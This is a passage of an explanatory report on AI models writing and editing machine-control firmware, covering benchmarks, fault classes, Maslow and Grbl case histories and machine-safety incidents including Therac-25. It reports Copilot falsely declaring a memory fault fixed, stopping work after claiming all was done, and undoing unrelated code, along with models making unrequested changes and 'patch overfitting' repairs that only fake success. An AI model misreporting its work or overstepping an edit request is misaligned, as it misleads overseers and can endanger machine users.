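The other conditions suggest that some models can repair a fault more easily than they can find it. In tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4 runs when it could neither test its work nor try again, and still passed only 4 when it could test its work. It passed 10 when it could submit repeatedly and received detailed messages from the hidden tests. A machine's owner can seldom give feedback that precise.

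*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run factory equipment by repeating a short cycle of reading inputs, applying rules and updating outputs. The study compared every output with that of a reference program after every cycle. Across four ways of using the models, 84.0% of the programs compiled and 72.1% passed. When the models wrote each program in a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did best, with 84.4%.

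Some faults lasted only a moment. One program by GPT-4o, an older model, had to shift values along a row of four outputs, but it updated them in the wrong order, so a new value spread to all four at once. The outputs were wrong for two cycles, until a reset made them match the reference again. On a real machine, two wrong cycles could be enough to switch a relay. Chen and colleagues examined 157 failures in which the program ran but gave wrong outputs, and found that checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them.

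In single attempts, the pass rate fell from 87.2% for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines to 48.6% for those with more than 80. Longer programs usually do harder things, so length alone may not be the cause. The longest reference program had 170 lines, while a motion controller such as Grbl has thousands.

Chen and colleagues also had each model write five versions of a program and choose among them using tests it had written beforehand. This raised the average pass rate from 74.6% to 83.3%. The gap between the share of programs that compiled and the share that worked stayed about the same, partly because a model that misreads the request can make the same mistake in its tests.

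### Describing the logic and writing it

Programmers often build control logic as a state machine, which is a set of states (such as idle, running and Grbl's alarm) and rules for moving between them. In *RealEmbedBench* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues collected 80 state machines from open-source projects. Their wider collection includes the printer firmware Marlin and the drone software ArduPilot. They asked six models to turn written requirements into a diagram of the states, and to write code from either the requirements or a diagram.

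The five large models did fairly well with the diagrams, including 72% to 76% of the correct states and 56% to 69% of the correct transitions. Their code scored only 0.37 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models understand the structure of a state machine better than they can implement it.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the two scores measure different things. The code score measures how closely the code resembles the original project's, and nobody ran the code for this task. A correct program written in another style would lose points.

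Huang and colleagues examined the faults in a sample of 50 incorrect answers. In 38% of them, the code used functions that did not exist in the project or did not fit it. A compiler would catch many of these. In 32%, the code checked a condition at the wrong moment. For example, when one device's connection timer ran out, the device was supposed to perform a factory reset if this was its first connection, and otherwise only log a warning. The model's version moved to the disconnected state before checking whether this was the first connection. In 22% of the answers, the model had merged separate branches, in one case losing the path for retrying after a failure. Code with either of these last two kinds of fault can compile, and the faults may not show up during normal operation.

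### Changes to existing firmware

An owner usually wants a small change to a large program that already works. Most of the tasks above involve writing a new program, but several of the results are indirectly relevant to edits.

Models score lower when they see less of the surrounding code. Huang and colleagues asked models to write single functions for existing projects and withheld parts of each project. Gemini 3.1 Pro's similarity score fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when it received none of the surrounding material. Hiding only the code just before and after the function lowered the models' scores by 14% to 17%. These scores again measure resemblance, but they suggest that someone who pastes one function into a chat window gets a worse edit than someone whose agent can read the whole project.

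Huang and colleagues did run the code when they asked models to adapt existing functions to a different operating system for small devices. For the five large models, 70% to 78% of the adapted functions passed their tests, which numbered about three per function. Typical faults were small losses of meaning. In one case, the original code distinguished a timeout from other errors, but the adapted version reported both as the same general error.

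Trying to improve firmware that already works can also break it. Shah and colleagues repeated their hardest radio task with an extra request to reduce the tag's power use once the link was running. With the purpose-built tools, the number of models that completed the task fell from five of six to one of six, partly because the extra work used up the time allowed and partly because changes meant to save power could shift the timing of the signal. In one run, the receiver stopped accepting messages after such a change, and the agent had to undo it.

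Tests that come with a project may not catch a bad edit either. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced programmers' changes to open-source software with changes written by GPT-4o and two other models, then ran each project's own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed in 124 cases, the most of the three. When the researchers inspected 212 changes by hand, they found incorrect ones that fixed only some of the places that needed it, solved the wrong problem or changed nothing. An unchanged program can pass if the tests never exercise the reported fault. The projects were general software and GPT-4o is an old model, so the results are weak evidence about firmware edits today, but the gaps are in the tests and would remain with a better model.

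*PhantomRun* (2026) studies existing embedded projects, including Zephyr, and reports 1,989 failed Zephyr builds in six months. It covers only the repair of code that does not compile, and it uses small, older models such as CodeLlama. Its results do not show whether a repaired program would control a machine correctly.

Models may also change more than the user requested. Englhardt and colleagues observed in 2023 that GPT-era models sometimes did this, and that the extra changes could easily go unnoticed. They advised users to state which parts of the program must stay the same. This advice is still easy to follow, but it does not ensure that the model complies.

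### How far the tests resemble a real request

A model that passes 98% of EmbedGym's tasks could still do worse on a router's controller. EmbedGym tasks usually start with no existing program, so there is no working code for the agent to break. In Grbl, a new feature can work correctly and still delay the step routine enough to disturb the motors. Chen and colleagues advance a simulated clock by a fixed amount each cycle, so their results do not show whether a program would finish its work in time on a real chip.

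Few of the tasks involve powerful moving parts. In EmbedGym, 25 of the 117 designs fall under motion or actuators, and the parts are simulated. In the tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the firmware sends the simulator a line of text such as `ACT PUMP ON` instead of switching a real pin, so a reversed output or a wrong pin number cannot occur. None of these tests includes a cutter that jams, a motor that loses steps or a relay that sticks.

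The requests are also much more precise than most owners could write. EmbedGym's descriptions specify how often to read a sensor, how to format the output and which pin each part uses. García-Carrasco and colleagues made sure that every hidden check matched a requirement in the text. Someone who understands the machine but not its firmware may not know that a timeout is needed, or that the program should handle old sensor data in a particular way.

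The closest evidence on less experienced users comes from Englhardt and colleagues, who gave 15 people hardware tasks, some with help from GPT-4. The success rate for building a radio sensor rose from 25% to 100% when participants had a guide to working with the model. One successful participant had no experience with hardware or C++. However, all 15 had a background in electrical engineering or computer science, so none were non-experts in the sense used here.

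Several of them wanted to see the shape of the pulse and asked GPT-4 for a program to read "an analog heart rate sensor" and transmit the values. GPT-4 often treated the sensor's signal as the heart rate itself and wrote a program that sent a single number from time to time. The program compiled and ran, but it didn't do what they had meant. A router owner's request for a pause when the dust extractor stops is similarly ambiguous, because the owner hasn't specified whether the spindle should stop too.

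## How can an edit that compiles make a machine misbehave?

Most faults that get past a compiler belong to a few classes, and programmers made them long before language models wrote code. For example, Prusa's *3.13.1 Firmware for MK2.5 and MK2.5S* corrected a fault that kept the Z axis of some printers from lifting properly during calibration and in some cases made the nozzle crash into the heated bed.

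The constructed examples for three of the classes below all use an imaginary router with 80 steps per millimetre, moving at 100 mm/s. Its motor needs 8,000 steps per second, or one every 125 microseconds.

### Reversed signals

A pin is either high or low, and the wiring determines which state means "pressed" or "on". In Grbl's standard setup, the chip holds each limit input high and a pressed switch pulls it low. Many cheap relay boards also switch on when their pin goes low. Code that treats high as "on" still compiles, but on such a board it would start the dust extractor or spindle when the program calls for a stop.

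Grbl's limit-switch file, *limits.c* (Jeon and Skogsrud), reads the switches through one function that applies the user's polarity setting. A new feature that reads the pin directly bypasses this setting, so it can interpret the switch correctly on one machine and incorrectly on another.

The effect of a reversed setting also depends on the firmware's build options. By default, Grbl raises the alarm when a limit pin changes in either direction, so pressing the switch stops the machine even if the setting is wrong. Two build options make Grbl check the pin's state before raising the alarm. With either option on, a reversed setting makes Grbl read a pressed switch as released, so the carriage keeps driving into the end of the axis. Grbl raises the alarm only when the carriage backs off the switch.

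Homing usually exposes this mistake, because Grbl reports a failure if a switch still reads as pressed after the carriage has moved away. Grbl does not test a door sensor or a newly added input this way, so if either signal is reversed, the machine runs normally until that input changes.

### Wrong units and numbers that do not fit

Grbl measures speed in millimetres per minute, so a speed of 100 mm/s must be written in the code as 6,000. If an edit enters 100 instead, the machine moves at one-sixtieth of the intended speed and the owner notices. If an edit multiplies by 60 a speed that is already in millimetres per minute, the tool moves through the material at the axis's maximum rate.

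A number can also be too large for the memory that holds it. A 16-bit signed integer covers −32,768 to 32,767.

```c
// Constructed example (a): convert a target to steps
int16_t target_steps = lround(target_mm * steps_per_mm);
```

A target of 500 mm requires 500 × 80 = 40,000 steps. The variable keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which represent 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536 steps. At 80 steps per millimetre, that is −319.2 mm, so a carriage that should move 500 mm right from zero instead moves 319.2 mm left or hits the end of the axis on the way.

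Every target up to about 409 mm works correctly, so small test pieces won't show the fault. Soft limits may not catch it either, because Grbl checks the target against the permitted travel in millimetres, before converting it to steps, and 500 mm is within that travel.

Jeon and Skogsrud have almost the same line in *limits.c*, but they store the result in a 32-bit integer, which at 80 steps per millimetre is enough for nearly 27 km. (Grbl's positions normally run from zero into negative numbers, which would swap the signs in the example but not change the size of the error.)

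However, Grbl uses a 16-bit number for the step count of each short segment of a move. This is safe because the whole buffer holds no more than about 400 steps at this speed. A model that copies this type into position code produces example (a). The C type `int` causes similar trouble. It has 16 bits on the Arduino Uno and 32 on the ESP32, so the same line can work on one controller and fail on the other.

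Grbl's own developers made a range error in a function that printed numbers. Values of a million or more could crash the controller, and the developers fixed this by adding three bytes to the function's buffer.

### Slow code in an interrupt

People often add messages to a program to find out what it is doing. A serial link normally sends 10 bits per character, so a 20-character message at 115,200 baud (bits per second) takes 200 ÷ 115,200 seconds, or about 1.74 milliseconds. If the function that sends the message is "blocking", the program waits until the last character has left.

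```c
// Constructed example (b): a message inside the step routine
ISR(TIMER1_COMPA_vect) {
  send_step_pulse();
  if (--step_count == 0) send_blocking("Segment is complete.");
}
```

The motor should receive about 14 steps in 1.74 milliseconds. If someone put this message into Grbl's step routine, every timer interrupt during that time would return without stepping the motor because the routine would still be busy. The pulses would stop abruptly and then resume at full speed. A heavy carriage can't stop and restart that quickly, so the motor may slip, and Grbl's pulse count would not show the slip.

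At 5 mm/s the steps in this example are 2.5 milliseconds apart, so the message fits between them. Someone who tests the change with a slow jog would find nothing wrong.

According to comments in Grbl's source, the step routine typically takes 5 microseconds and at most 25. Sending the message from that routine would take about 50 times the 33 microseconds available. Sending it from the main program would be harmless because the step buffer covers the delay. Grbl also puts outgoing text in a separate 90-byte buffer, so the program rarely has to wait for the text to be sent.

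Saving a value to permanent memory on the Uno can cause the same problem, because the chip has to switch off its interrupts during the write. In older versions of Grbl, this could lose steps and corrupt incoming data. Grbl now finishes or stops its motion before such a write. An edit that saves a count of finished parts without this step could bring the fault back.

The Maslow's firmware triggers an emergency stop if the delay between calls to the machine's update function is extreme. A log in *Interstitial Firmware Releases* shows one such stop, after 1,001 milliseconds had passed since the last call. A delay of about 100 milliseconds would not have triggered it.

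### Data shared between an interrupt and the main program

The Uno's chip handles 8 bits at a time, so it reads a 32-bit position byte by byte. Suppose the position is 255 steps, stored as 0 in the second byte and 255 in the lowest. The main program reads 255 from the lowest byte. Before it reads the second byte, the step interrupt moves the position on to 256, stored as 1 in the second byte and 0 in the lowest. The main program then reads 1 from the second byte and gets a position of 256 + 255 = 511 steps, which is 6.4 mm, when the machine is actually at 3.2 mm.

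A feature that switches a relay at a certain position would then switch it at the wrong one. This can happen only when a carry passes from one byte to the next and the interrupt falls between the instructions that read them, so hours of testing may not reveal it. The usual remedy is to block interrupts for the instant it takes to copy the number. Marking the variable `volatile` makes the compiler fetch the value from memory every time, but an interrupt can still change the value partway through the read.

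Alarm flags can disappear in a similar way. To set one flag, the chip reads a byte, changes one bit and writes the byte back. If a limit switch interrupt sets the alarm flag between the read and the write, the main program erases it by writing back the old value. Jeon and Skogsrud set these flags with special "atomic" functions, which no interrupt can split. Replacing one of these functions with the ordinary C operator `|=` looks like a simplification, but in rare cases it loses an alarm.

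Bad timing can also cause faults over longer periods. In October 2025, Lang described a fault in which the Maslow's firmware could save a retracted belt's length before the command to set that length to zero had taken effect. The machine would later move using a badly wrong length.

### Alarms and recovery paths that no longer work

A machine may run for months without using the code that handles an open door, a failed sensor or a restart after a crash. A new feature can break that code without changing a line of it.

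Adding a laser mode to the Grbl firmware stopped an existing safety-door function from working correctly. The function restored the spindle and coolant to their earlier state after someone closed the door. Laser mode can change the spindle output with every planned move, so the developers had to repair the restore function separately. An ordinary test of the laser would not have exposed the fault, because it would not include opening the door during a cut.

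In a comment in *limits.c*, Jeon and Skogsrud also warn against wiring an emergency stop to a limit input, because Grbl disables the limit interrupt during homing. If a user asks a model to turn a spare limit input into a stop button, the button could work in every test except one made while the machine is homing.

In other cases the program detects the problem and then carries on. In *If you have had a problem with all belts feeding out slowly*, an owner broke two belts around the end of calibration. Lang passed on the maintainer's explanation for at least one of the breaks. The firmware had detected a frame larger than the permitted maximum and, instead of stopping, lowered its figure for the size to that maximum. The motors then tried to pull the belts shorter than the real frame allowed. Neither man said whether a person or a model had written that code. Release 1.13 replaced the automatic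 correction with an emergency stop.

### A configuration file that no longer matches

The firmware and its settings can each be correct but incompatible with each other. On a forum for home-built routers, Reese (2026) learned that the Jackpot controller comes in two versions, which need different FluidNC configuration files. V1 Engineering's *auto squaring* covers machines with two motors on one axis, which rely on stored corrections to keep the gantry square. A firmware update erases those corrections. The machine would still home as usual, so the owner might not notice until the corners of a workpiece are no longer square.

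Maslow release 1.13 had a more serious mismatch, which Bar explained in *Version 1.13 has some problems!*. The code that stored the firmware's version identifier could write past the end of its memory. The damage varied, but it often disrupted the reading of the anchor positions from the configuration file. The firmware then fell back on built-in defaults, which nobody had updated to match the file's new structure, so the machine started in a state that made no sense.

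The owner in *Belts Spooled Out Apparently at Random* seems to have met this fault. When he asked his machine to jog, it rapidly spooled out all four belts, and he cut the power. The next day a message warned that the configuration file might be corrupt. After several restarts, the status was "ready to cut", and the same thing happened. During a later jog, one belt snapped. Another owner attributed the problem to the 1.13 fault. Lang added that wrong anchor positions usually contribute to such cases. Nobody confirmed either explanation for this machine.

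The fault was hard to find because it came and went. Some restarts worked, and reloading the files seemed to help for a while. The discussions don't show whether a model wrote the code.

### A protective check that looks like the fault

A check that stops the machine can look like a bug to its user. Lasse, the Maslow owner who later broke a spool, reported such a case in *Version 1.15 is Out*. If he released the belts' tension before switching off, the machine started in an "Unknown" state, and he had to retract and extend all the belts again. Bar thought it sounded like a bug and suggested that Lasse try the AI repair system. Copilot wrote a fix, and Lasse got a compiled build.

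Lang then explained that the behaviour was deliberate. Each belt's sensor measures an angle within one turn, and one turn corresponds to 40 mm of belt. At startup, the firmware compares the angle with the saved one. It corrects for a shift of up to about 10 mm either way, and requires the full belt routine if the angle falls in the other half of the turn. But a belt that slips 35 mm ends up at the same angle as one that slipped 5 mm the other way. The firmware would correct for the 5 mm slip instead, and the length would be wrong by 40 mm. To limit this risk, the firmware saved positions only while the belts were tight.

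Bar thought the change was probably safe, because the machine measures the belts when it tightens them and refuses to continue if they do not fit the stored frame. Lasse had not yet tried the build and said he would not push for it if it harmed precision. The discussion might have ended with Copilot's fix if Lang had not been reading the thread.

Limit switches can lead to the same kind of repair, because electrical noise on a long wire can look like a press. John, who owns an OX router, turned off Grbl's hard limits to finish a job one day when noise kept triggering them. In *Hard limits activating*, a contributor explains that Grbl's developers treat such alarms as a wiring problem, to be fixed with filters on the switch inputs. A model that can edit only the code might instead add a software filter that accepts a press only after it has lasted 50 milliseconds.

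```c
// Constructed example (c): ignore short pulses from the switch
if (!limit_pressed()) last_open = now_ms();
else if (now_ms() - last_open >= 50) start_feed_hold();
```

At 100 mm/s, the carriage travels 100 × 0.05 = 5 mm before the code reacts. The feed hold then slows it at 500 mm/s², which takes another 10 mm:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 100² ÷ (2 × 500) = 10 mm

The carriage therefore stops 15 mm past the point where it pressed the switch. If the frame is only 10 mm past that point, the carriage hits it at about 71 mm/s. In a careful test at 10 mm/s, the carriage would stop after 0.6 mm and the filter would seem to work well.

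Grbl's real code differs from the example in both respects. Its optional filter is off by default and waits about 32 milliseconds, during which the machine travels 3.2 mm at this speed. Grbl halts abruptly at a limit switch and uses the gentler feed hold for soft limits, where every move already in the queue ends inside the permitted travel. Using a feed hold for the switches as well would preserve the machine's position, so a model could easily present it as an improvement.

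Jeon and Skogsrud write that their filter helps with bouncing switches but does not fix them. The filter had also been reading the pin incorrectly for the setting, according to a change note for Grbl's *system.c*.

Users may not find out that a protection has been removed. When an owner in *Do you already have good experience with 1.13?* asked what the release would change for him, Lang posted a summary he had asked GitHub to generate. It listed the disabling of soft limits under "Minor Fixes", along with compiler warnings and log messages. The owner, a mechanical engineer, replied that he did not understand 90% of the list.

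### The Maslow calibration grid

The fullest public record of AI-written firmware under test on a real machine comes from October 2025. To calibrate, a Maslow moves through a grid of points, measures its belts at each one and calculates where the anchors are. Bar opened a GitHub issue for firmware that would choose the grid size automatically. Copilot wrote the code under Lang's direction. In *Testing needed automatic calibration grid generation*, Lang (2025) then asked other owners to try it.

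Ian Abbott, a volunteer, ran the first build on a machine whose anchors were more than 4 metres apart, around a table of 2,400 by 1,200 mm. The build set a grid 1,470 mm high, and the machine headed off the edge. Abbott had half expected this and cut the power. He entered the table's dimensions and tried again, but the machine headed for the same edge. Lang then realised that the code checked the grid against the frame but not against the work area.

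The code also calculated the grid before taking its first six measurements, so it used old values from the configuration file, as Lang noted in *Testing needed on Pending patches*. Moving the calculation after those measurements led to a long series of crashes. Lang found that one build checked the wrong variable and never calculated the grid. The next build reserved memory for 52 points but tried to measure 81. Abbott's configuration file seemed intact, though the testers had at first suspected it was corrupted. After a crash, FluidNC had skipped the file and started with default settings.

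Copilot then found two variables without a starting value, set both to 9, and wrote, "Perfect! I've fixed the heap corruption issue." (The heap is memory that a program reserves while it runs.) Abbott ran that build several times. One run ended with the machine heading for the edge again, and two others crashed with memory errors.

The worst incident was on 9 October, when the machine moved in steps of about 12 mm, then travelled down the middle of the table and started to tip off the end as Abbott reached the power switch. His table was on wheels, so he could push it under the machine before releasing the belts. He found that the grid setting had changed to 100 by 100 mm. Nine points across 100 mm would be 12.5 mm apart, which fits the small steps. The cause of the change remained unclear, and Lang saw no sign in the logs that the automatic sizing had run.

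He had a theory about the final dive. A recent repair had shortened the list of target points to exactly the points in the grid. If the code that sent the machine home still read one more entry, it would take whatever value came next in memory as the target and send the machine there.

Copilot was also hard to work with. It sometimes repeated its plan for an hour without making a change, and Lang had to open a new issue each time. He was on his fifth by 9 October. Copilot occasionally undid unrelated code, and earlier improvements disappeared when the work moved to a new issue. According to Lang, after 23 commits (saved sets of changes) Copilot reported that everything in the original request was fixed and would not continue, even if it had broken other things. Lang eventually got a build that calibrated his machine from start to finish, but Copilot broke it when he asked for the debugging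 messages to be removed.

The wrong variable, the mismatch between 52 and 81 points and the lost improvements came from Copilot's edits. The oversized grid did too, though Bar's original plan had also based the grid on the frame. Several other problems in the same tests had different or unknown causes:

| Problem | Cause, as far as the testers established it |
|---|---|
| The machine headed off the table after Lang had limited the grid to 8 by 4 feet | Possibly the wrong firmware file, though Abbott was fairly sure he had loaded the latest |
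| The machine lost power in the middle of a run | The power plug came out |
| A firmware upload failed at 99% | Unknown; the upload worked after a restart |
| The belts slowly unwound | Unknown; Lang had seen this before and was collecting reports of it |
| The controller seemed to alternate between two configuration files | Unknown; the memory fault that Bar later fixed in 1.13 may be related |
| The serial connection dropped after point 54 | Unknown; the log ended just as the machine should have finished |
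| Calibration failed to find the anchors on 11 October | Possibly poor measurements; repeated readings of one belt differed by 3.4 mm, above the limit of 2.5 mm |

Later that autumn, Lang suggested closing all the proposed changes for automatic grids and revisiting the idea later. Release 1.15 included the feature, and one owner's calibration with it scored about as well as an earlier successful calibration. Bar did not explain how much of the earlier code he had used.

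### Why the model makes these mistakes

Some facts that matter are not in the code, such as the height of Abbott's table, which Copilot could not know unless someone told it. Other facts appear only in comments, which the compiler ignores. For example, the file that assigns Grbl's pins has a comment that all step pins must be on the same port, a group of pins that the chip can set in one operation. In *GRBL 2 axis movement problem*, a user had edited this file by hand and changed the X step pin from bit 2 to bit 0. The compiler accepts either number, but on the Uno, bit 0 of that port is the pin that receives commands from the computer.

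Requests also leave things out. "Choose the grid size automatically" does not specify whether the grid must fit the frame, the table or the sheet of wood. People who had used the machine would probably think of the table's edge, but the first version of the code did not include it. Lasse described the belt routine as a nuisance, and Copilot could not tell from his report that the routine protected the machine from a wrong belt length.

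Code elsewhere in the program may depend on the edited lines with no visible link to them. In normal operation, Grbl's function for preparing motion segments can take several milliseconds without harm. But the homing routine, in a different file, calls the same function between checks of the limit switches, and according to a comment there, the call should take no longer than 200 microseconds. A model that adds a calculation to the function may never open the homing file. The compiler doesn't check timing, so the edit would compile, and the machine would cut normally but react late to its limit switches when homing.

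Models also tend to fix the symptoms a user can see. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) describes "patch overfitting", in which a repair passes the tests but leaves the underlying defect in place. The study covered GPT-4o and other models of that period writing software for small devices. One generated program was supposed to process a dataset and save the result. It printed a success message naming the new file but never saved the file. Copilot's starting value of 9 was a similar repair. It removed one plausible cause of the crash, but the crashes continued.

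Clearing compiler warnings can become the goal in the same way. In late October 2025, Bar found that the Maslow's main firmware placed the calibration grid off centre and crashed on the first jog. Lang mainly suspected a change Copilot had made only to clear some compiler warnings. The warnings were gone, but he was not sure he had run a full calibration afterwards. Nobody in the discussion proved that this change caused the faults, and Bar had to go back through everything they had recently merged.

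## What harm can faulty control software do?

A firmware fault does harm only through something the chip controls, such as a motor, a cutter, a heater or a laser. The mildest result is a ruined part, such as a sheet of plywood wasted because a motor slipped and the rest of the cut landed in the wrong place. Damage to the machine usually costs more, as it did for the Maslow owners whose belts snapped. A person can be hurt only if they are within reach of the tool, in the path of something it throws, or near a fire.

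Damage to a machine can make it dangerous to people. A hobbyist, Wolschon, was showing a home-built milling machine at an event when it ran too far and drove its cutter into the mount. The spindle jammed and its controller began to smoke. He pressed the emergency stop, but the fuse had already blown. With a new fuse the spindle ran again, but he could no longer change its speed or stop it, which put anyone near the cutter at risk. He did not say whether firmware, G-code or a setup mistake had made the machine run too far.

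### Moving axes and a spinning tool

The imaginary router from the earlier examples moves at 100 mm/s. If an edit gives its controller a wrong position, the carriage could move towards the end of the axis while the owner is adjusting a clamp there. If the owner takes one second to notice and press the emergency stop, the carriage will already have moved 100 mm.

It also pushes hard. For a motor with a torque of 1 newton-metre and a screw that advances 8 mm per turn, the force before friction is:

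force = 2π × torque ÷ advance per turn = 2π × 1 ÷ 0.008 ≈ 785 newtons

If friction takes half of this, the carriage still presses with a force equal to the weight of about 40 kg. It keeps pressing when it meets a hand, because the controller receives no signal that anything is in the way. The cutter does more damage than the carriage. At 24,000 revolutions per minute, a cutter with two edges makes 800 cuts per second, so a finger that touches it for a tenth of a second is cut 80 times.

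Normally, a faulty move injures no one because soft limits reject it, a limit switch halts the motors, or the carriage stalls against the frame with nobody's hand in between. An edit can disable the soft limits and the limit switch. A physical guard still works after a bad edit, but many hobby routers have none. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Machining centre*, a regulator's guide to industrial CNC machines, calls for guard panels strong enough to stop a thrown tool. It lists cuts, amputation and death among the possible results of unexpected movement during cleaning and adjustment, and includes an instruction to lock out all power supplies before that work.

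### A motor that starts unasked

Machines that start unexpectedly have injured many people in factories. *Moving Parts of Machines* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, cites a Swedish study of 177 accidents with automated equipment. In 84% of them, a machine part that started unexpectedly caused the injury. In a typical sequence, a worker frees a jammed workpiece, the piece slides into position, a sensor detects it, and the machine starts with the worker's hand still inside.

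A firmware edit can create the same sequence on a router. Suppose a model adds the dust extractor pause from the earlier example and also writes code that resumes the job when the extractor restarts. The user clears a blocked hose near the cutter, suction returns, and the carriage moves. In standard Grbl, a feed hold lasts until someone sends a command to resume, so the new code alone creates the danger.

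Another article in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) reports that most accidents with machines of this kind happen outside normal production, during work such as setup, programming, test runs and troubleshooting, when people are usually in the danger zone. Someone trying out new firmware does these jobs repeatedly, because each failed attempt leads to another test run. The owner often leans over the machine during these runs to see what it does.

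### A heater that stays on

A 3D printer's firmware increases power to the heater whenever the measured temperature is below the target. If the temperature sensor slips out of the hot part, the sensor cools and its reading falls. The firmware responds with more power, so the heater gets hotter while the reading stays low. This fault, called thermal runaway, can melt nearby plastic parts and set fire to their surroundings.

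A loose heater has the same effect. In a case Hackaday (2016) described, the heating element shook loose from the part it was meant to warm, the firmware kept adding power, and the printer burned out. Its metal frame limited the fire.

Firmware can detect the mismatch by checking whether the temperature reading rises as it should after the heater has been on for a while. If it hasn't, the program switches off all heaters and stops the print. One Hackaday reader wrote that this check in Marlin had saved their printer several times after a sensor came loose. Two lines in Marlin's configuration file control the check, one for the nozzle and one for the bed, so anyone who rebuilds the firmware from an incomplete file can lose the protection without touching the heating code.

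Manufacturers have also sold printers without thermal runaway protection. The best-known is the Anet A8, whose early firmware lacked it, according to Fabbaloo's *3D Printer Safety* (2018). That article describes a fire on an A8 whose owner had added cable strain relief, a fused power supply and extra fans. It also attributes the model's bad reputation to low-grade components, so the missing protection may not explain every A8 fire. A fuse offers little help against thermal runaway, because a heater that stays on draws its normal current. Anet later turned the protection on, and it became a de facto standard among desktop printer makers, according to Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway*.

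Even so, the check was missing from the heated bed of a later printer, the Anycubic Mega Zero V2. In *LiveStream Followup*, the firmware supplier TH3D Studio disconnected the bed heater and set the bed to 60 °C. The firmware raised no alarm in more than 15 minutes, although the bed could not warm up. The supplier concluded that the protection was disabled and offered free replacement firmware. Changing the firmware would make this printer safer, and an owner with a coding agent could plausibly make the same improvement.

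But the check runs on the same chip as the heater control and acts through the same electronic switch. If the chip freezes with the heater on, or the switch fails in the closed position, only something outside the firmware can cut the power.

Printers also catch fire for reasons unrelated to software. *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (2024), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 12,800 printers with a bed cable that could short-circuit when bent or damaged. Bambu Lab had received 19 reports of damaged cables, one of which had sparked, and no reports of injuries. The Lincolnite (2016) reported on the inquest into an English teenager's death in a fire that began at a 3D printer. The coroner found that hairspray used on the printer had filled a small office with propane, which a spark or the hot plate ignited, and that flash paper stored nearby then caught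 fire.

### A laser that stays on

A laser cutter limits the heat each spot receives by keeping the beam moving. A 10-watt beam that is 0.1 mm wide and moves at 100 mm/s crosses its own width in a millisecond, so it delivers 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 joules to each spot. If the carriage stops with the beam on, one spot receives a thousand times that amount, 10 joules, every second.

A stalled motor, a frozen program or a missing "laser off" command can leave a laser on. On one home-built machine, a 10-watt laser finished a test pattern, returned to its home position and stayed there at full power while the owner was out of the garage. It burned a hole an inch wide and 1.5 inches deep into the wooden bed, with an air jet feeding the burn. The owner found the garage full of smoke but saw no open flame. The laser later did the same thing over a ceramic tile he had placed there as a precaution. Garbled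 commands on the serial line were one suspected cause, but nobody confirmed it.

Grbl's laser mode can scale the beam's power with the carriage's speed, so the beam turns off when planned motion stops. An edit to the motion code or the spindle output could break that link. A laser of this power can also injure an eye faster than a person can blink, even by reflection, so the beam only has to come on once while the cover is open to cause harm.

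### The Therac-25 overdoses

Faulty control software has killed medical patients. The Canadian company AECL installed eleven of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed six massive overdoses that the machines gave between June 1985 and January 1987.

AECL's two earlier models were based on machines that hospitals had already used without a computer. The computer made them more convenient, and the original hardware interlocks stayed in place. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of the protection these interlocks had provided and left some of them out. One person wrote the program, building on older code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without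 justifying the figure.

A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years before the first serious accident there. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. She was practised, so this took less than 8 seconds.

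The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, but a coding mistake made the program check for edits only during the first part of that time. One part of the program used the corrected entry to position a turntable, which holds different equipment in the beam for each mode. Another part kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two matched. This kind of fault, whose result depends on the order in which two processes finish, is called a race condition.

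The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient lost the use of his left arm and both legs and died five months later.

AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day, could not reproduce the message, and reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could trigger the fault at will, which took practice because it appeared only when they typed fast. As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the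 cursor-up key and tape its contacts open.

The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeated a test several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which holds at most 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died that April from complications of the overdose.

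The same kind of mistake sent the imaginary router to −319.2 mm, although the router's result depended on distance and this one depends on timing. If a fault appears on one pass in 256, ten trials at random moments have about a 4% chance of exposing it.

Leveson and Turner also report that the older Therac-20 contained the software error behind the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The software made the same mistake as in Tyler, but separate hardware circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt.

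The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually required a hardware interlock on the turntable as well as the software corrections. AECL also added a circuit that cuts the beam after a single unsafe pulse. When the FDA reviewed the paperwork for the turntable interlock, it found that AECL had written "high" for signals that should have been "low", and vice versa.

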